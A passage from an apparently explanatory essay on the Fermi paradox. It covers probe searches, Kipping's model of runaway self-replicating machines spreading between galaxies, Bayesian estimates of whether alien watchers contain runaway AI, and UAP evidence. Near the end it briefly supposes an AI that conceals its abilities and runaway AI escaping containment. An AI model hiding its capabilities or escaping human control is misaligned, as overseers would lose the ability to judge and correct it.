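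1 / (2 − s)

The table combines their estimates of s with the map resolutions listed in *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026). A technosignature is an observable trace of technology.

| Place | Detail of the best maps | Share searched, as of 2011 | Chance of no probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | Not listed | 70–100% | 77–100% |
| Moon | 0.5 metres | At most 50% | At most 67% |
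| Mars | 1 metre for 1% of the surface, 100 metres overall | At most 10% | At most 53% |
| Asteroid belt and beyond | About 400 metres for Ceres, one of the best-mapped bodies | At most 0.1% | About 50% |

Searches beyond Mars have hardly changed the odds that artefacts are there. Even the figure for the Moon overstates how much the searches have ruled out, because a ten-metre probe and a ten-metre boulder look alike from orbit. Researchers have trained software to spot an Apollo landing site in lunar images, but according to Vidal and colleagues, nobody has yet searched all the images systematically. Ivliev's argument from the absence of artefacts is therefore premature for any small enough to have been missed.

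Some astronomers look for probes orbiting Earth. On a photographic plate from April 1950, before the first satellite, one team found nine points of light that were missing from a plate taken half an hour earlier. Vidal and colleagues report that critics think the points could be flaws in the photographic emulsion. In *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System*, Villarroel, Watters and colleagues (2025) searched Earth's shadow, where satellites cannot glint in direct sunlight, so the search could detect only probes with their own lights. They found some uncatalogued flashes, but identifying the sources would take further observations.

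Interstellar objects passing through the solar system can also be searched for signals. In *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope*, Jacobson-Bell, Croft and colleagues (2025) report listening to 3I/ATLAS the day before its closest approach to Earth in December 2025. They heard nothing, though they would have noticed a transmitter of about a tenth of a watt, which is weaker than a mobile phone. This rules out a probe that was transmitting towards us at the time on the frequencies they searched, but the object could still be a probe that was silent.

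Lunar soil could preserve evidence of civilisations that died long ago. In *Micron-Scale Technosignatures*, Pinault, Lacki and colleagues (2026) propose sifting it for microscopic fragments of alien industry, which could have drifted between stars and collected on the Moon over four billion years. They calculate that finding none in a cubic metre would show that the galaxy's Sun-like stars have shed, on average, no more than a tenth of an Earth mass of durable artificial dust each. The search, which nobody has carried out, would test for widespread industry rather than a rare disaster, because if only one Sun-like star in 1,000 had ever had such industry, each of those stars would have to shed 100 Earth masses to reach the same average.

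### From one galaxy to many

Even if no runaway machine has ever started in the Milky Way, one could have come from another galaxy. In June 2026, Kipping extended Hart's and Tipler's arguments to the whole universe, using a model with only three inputs: how often a galaxy launches such machines, how fast they travel, and when the first launches became possible. In the model, any galaxy the machines reach can no longer produce observers. Kipping calls this "infection", though the process need not be biological or even malicious.

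The main idea is easiest to see in a universe that isn't expanding. Let n be the number of galaxies per unit of volume, λ (lambda) the rate at which each one launches machines, u their speed, and T the time since launches became possible. The fraction of galaxies overrun is then about

f = 1 − e^(−X), where X = πnλu³T⁴ / 3

Each launch fills a sphere whose volume grows as the cube of time, and the number of launches also grows with time, so X depends on the fourth power of T. Kipping's full calculation includes the expansion of the universe, which slows the spread.

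| Speed of the machines | First launches possible | Launches needed to overrun half of all galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang | 1 per 240,000 galaxies |
| 10% of light speed | 4.5 billion years after | 1 per million galaxies |
| Close to light speed | 4.5 billion years after | 1 per billion galaxies |

The 4.5 billion years is how long Earth took to produce a technological species. The later date adds the 2.8 billion years before the formation of the oldest rocky planets that astronomers have dated. In each case, about ten times as many launches would overrun 99.9 per cent of galaxies.

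This makes a runaway machine a problem for every civilisation, wherever it starts. At a tenth of light speed, a machine launched at the earlier date could by now have reached us from up to about 1.4 billion light years away. At Kipping's galaxy density, that region contains more than three million galaxies. If each had produced just one civilisation able to build such a machine, and each civilisation was 99.9999 per cent likely to refrain, we should still expect about three launches, though some would have been too late to reach us.

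Containment would have to work on the same scale. Guards who prevented every escape in the Milky Way would still have to repel machines from outside it, which might be able to draw on the resources of many galaxies. Kipping's model has no guards, so it shows what would happen without containment but doesn't test whether containment is possible.

A reader of Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) raised the more basic doubt that nobody knows whether a real machine could survive the journey and keep making good copies. The objection is serious because even the trip from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, would take 25 million years at a tenth of light speed. If no machine can last that long, machines cannot spread between galaxies and Kipping's result does not apply.

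### Why our survival is weak evidence

The absence of runaway machines here should give us little comfort, because observers like us can exist only where no destructive expansion has yet arrived. Given this selection effect, we should expect to observe our own survival whether runaway machines are common or have never existed. If machines had overrun 99.9 per cent of galaxies, all surviving observers would live in the remaining 0.1 per cent and find their surroundings intact.

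Kipping shows that the conclusion depends on how we reason from our own existence, which is disputed. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. We then learn very little from our survival, provided each possible universe has some observers.

Under the self-indication assumption, we also favour possible universes with more observers. Kipping supposes that civilisations and runaway machines become more common together, so that the number of surviving observers is proportional to

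λe^(−kλ)

where k is a constant that depends on the machines' speed and the time available. If λ is very low, few civilisations ever arise, and if it is very high, machines have left them nowhere to live. The number of observers is greatest when kλ is 1, which means that machines have overrun 63 per cent of galaxies. On this view, our existence slightly favours a universe with runaway machines over one without them. But the result depends on civilisations and runaways rising together, and Kipping acknowledges that no theory of this kind of reasoning is settled.

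Observations of other galaxies are better evidence than observations of our own, because we could exist whether or not machines had visibly spread through those galaxies. But as with grabby civilisations, we would see slowly expanding machines long before they reached us, while fast ones would arrive soon after their light. Waste-heat surveys can therefore provide evidence against slow machines that run hot, but they would usually miss fast ones.

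### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how far such evidence should change someone's mind. Suppose a person initially thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that nobody else is within reach, a 20 per cent chance that somebody is containing runaway AI, and a 20 per cent chance that runaway machines have already spread or destroyed other civilisations. The example leaves out restraint, which would look nearly the same as an empty galaxy.

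The person then learns that searches have found no rebuilt galaxies and no alien machines. An empty universe was certain to produce that result. Suppose watchers had an even chance of escaping notice, and runaway machines only one chance in ten. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of the result gives

nobody: 0.6 × 1 = 0.60

containment: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

runaway machines: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

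The total is 0.72, and dividing each number by it gives 83 per cent for nobody, 14 per cent for containment and 3 per cent for runaway machines. The starting numbers are invented, but changing the other numbers shows what the answer depends on.

| Assumption | Nobody | Containment | Runaway machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 83% | 14% | 3% |
| Watchers can hide perfectly | 73% | 24% | 2% |
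| Runaway machines have an 80% chance of going unseen, because they travel almost as fast as light | 70% | 12% | 19% |
| Both changes | 63% | 21% | 17% |

If containment is perfectly concealed, the silence makes it more probable than it was before, but only because the silence counts against runaway machines. Nobody has found direct evidence of containment.

Perfect concealment also means that no future search can test for containment. In the example, an empty galaxy starts out three times as likely as a contained one. If each search has an even chance of finding any watchers, five independent failures make it 96 times as likely. If the watchers can hide perfectly, it stays three times as likely however many searches fail. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu therefore distinguish the idea that probes have gone unnoticed, which exploration can test, from the idea that aliens deliberately hide, which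 they consider untestable.

### Are watchers already here?

Lane thinks watchers are probably active on or near Earth. He argues that they could be absent only if humanity were the first spacefaring civilisation in the galaxy, all earlier ones had disappeared, or none could have reached us yet. He considers all three unlikely. But the first is not obviously unlikely, because the ranges that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used gave a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy, even before they took the silence into account.

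Lane also argues that some reports of unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP, the official term that has largely replaced UFOs) are evidence of alien visitors. He imagines a well-attested report that had a 50 per cent chance of occurring if aliens are here, but only a 5 per cent chance of occurring through a hoax or mistake. Such a report should raise a 1 per cent belief in visitors to 9 per cent, and a 10 per cent belief to 53 per cent.

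The calculation works for a single report chosen in advance, but people who study UAP choose the most puzzling cases from thousands. Project Blue Book, a US Air Force investigation, examined about 12,000 reports and left around 700 (6 per cent) unexplained. With that many to choose from, a few would probably look impressive even if aliens had never visited. The chance of having such a report without any visitors is then close to 100 per cent rather than 5 per cent, so the report is hardly evidence of visitors.

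Official investigations have not settled the matter. Vidal and colleagues write in a May 2026 review that investigators eventually explain 90 to 95 per cent of reports as planets, balloons, aircraft, instrument errors and the like. The rest often lack good enough data to identify anything, partly because militaries withhold data that could reveal what their sensors can do. The reviewers find no conclusive scientific result in the published government studies and do not think current data strongly support an alien explanation, though they want better instruments and more open research. Lane also accepts that there is no decisive evidence.

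The reports also do not fit either kind of visitor well. Watchers who could cross interstellar space and wanted to stay hidden should almost never appear in our skies, while those who did not mind being seen should have left much clearer evidence. Lane answers that even advanced machines sometimes fail, and that watchers might deceive us by exploiting what scientists and soldiers already believe. Occasional failures could produce a few sightings, but almost any evidence would fit the idea that watchers are deceiving us.

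Lane proposes a test of his hypothesis. He expects watchers to monitor advanced weapons and places where people create new knowledge, to avoid crowds, and to be seen mostly when somebody surprises them. Researchers would rank sighting reports by how well attested and hard to explain they were, then check whether the strongest ones matched this behaviour more often than chance would predict. A mismatch would count against the hypothesis. Even a strong match would not show that the visitors were aliens, because a foreign government's spy drones would also watch weapons sites and avoid witnesses.

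### AI on Earth as a test

A more direct prediction of the containment argument is that any nearby watchers should stop us before we release a runaway AI. Nobody has visibly intervened. As of late 2026, AI systems write much of the software at the companies that build them and do a growing share of AI research, but they still depend on people for chips, electricity and rockets, and none can build a self-replicating probe.

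The lack of intervention counts more heavily against containment the higher the chance, g, that watchers would have acted visibly by now. In the worked example, the probability of containment started at 20 per cent and fell to 14 per cent after the searches. Taking the lack of intervention into account multiplies the odds of containment by 1 − g. The probability then falls to 13 per cent if g is 10 per cent, to 7 per cent if g is 50 per cent, and to below 2 per cent if g is 90 per cent.

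Nobody knows g, because it depends on what would provoke the watchers. They might act when a species builds computers, when its AI begins to improve itself, when machines can run an industry without people, or only when a probe is ready to leave for another star. The lack of intervention counts most against watchers who feared an AI that could conceal its abilities, because they should have acted early. Watchers with a strong force already in the solar system could safely wait, since a replicator would need decades to reach even the nearest star.

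Watchers might also have acted without our noticing, perhaps by sabotaging a project so that it looked like an ordinary failure. If they destroy whole civilisations, the selection effect applies again, because only civilisations they have not yet attacked can notice the lack of an attack. Our experience so far is therefore better evidence against watchers who would intervene early, openly and peacefully than against those who would wait and then annihilate us.

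The test will become stronger if AI on Earth becomes able to mine, manufacture and launch without human help. If such machines left for other stars and nothing stopped them, it would be hard to argue that anyone nearby was enforcing a ban.
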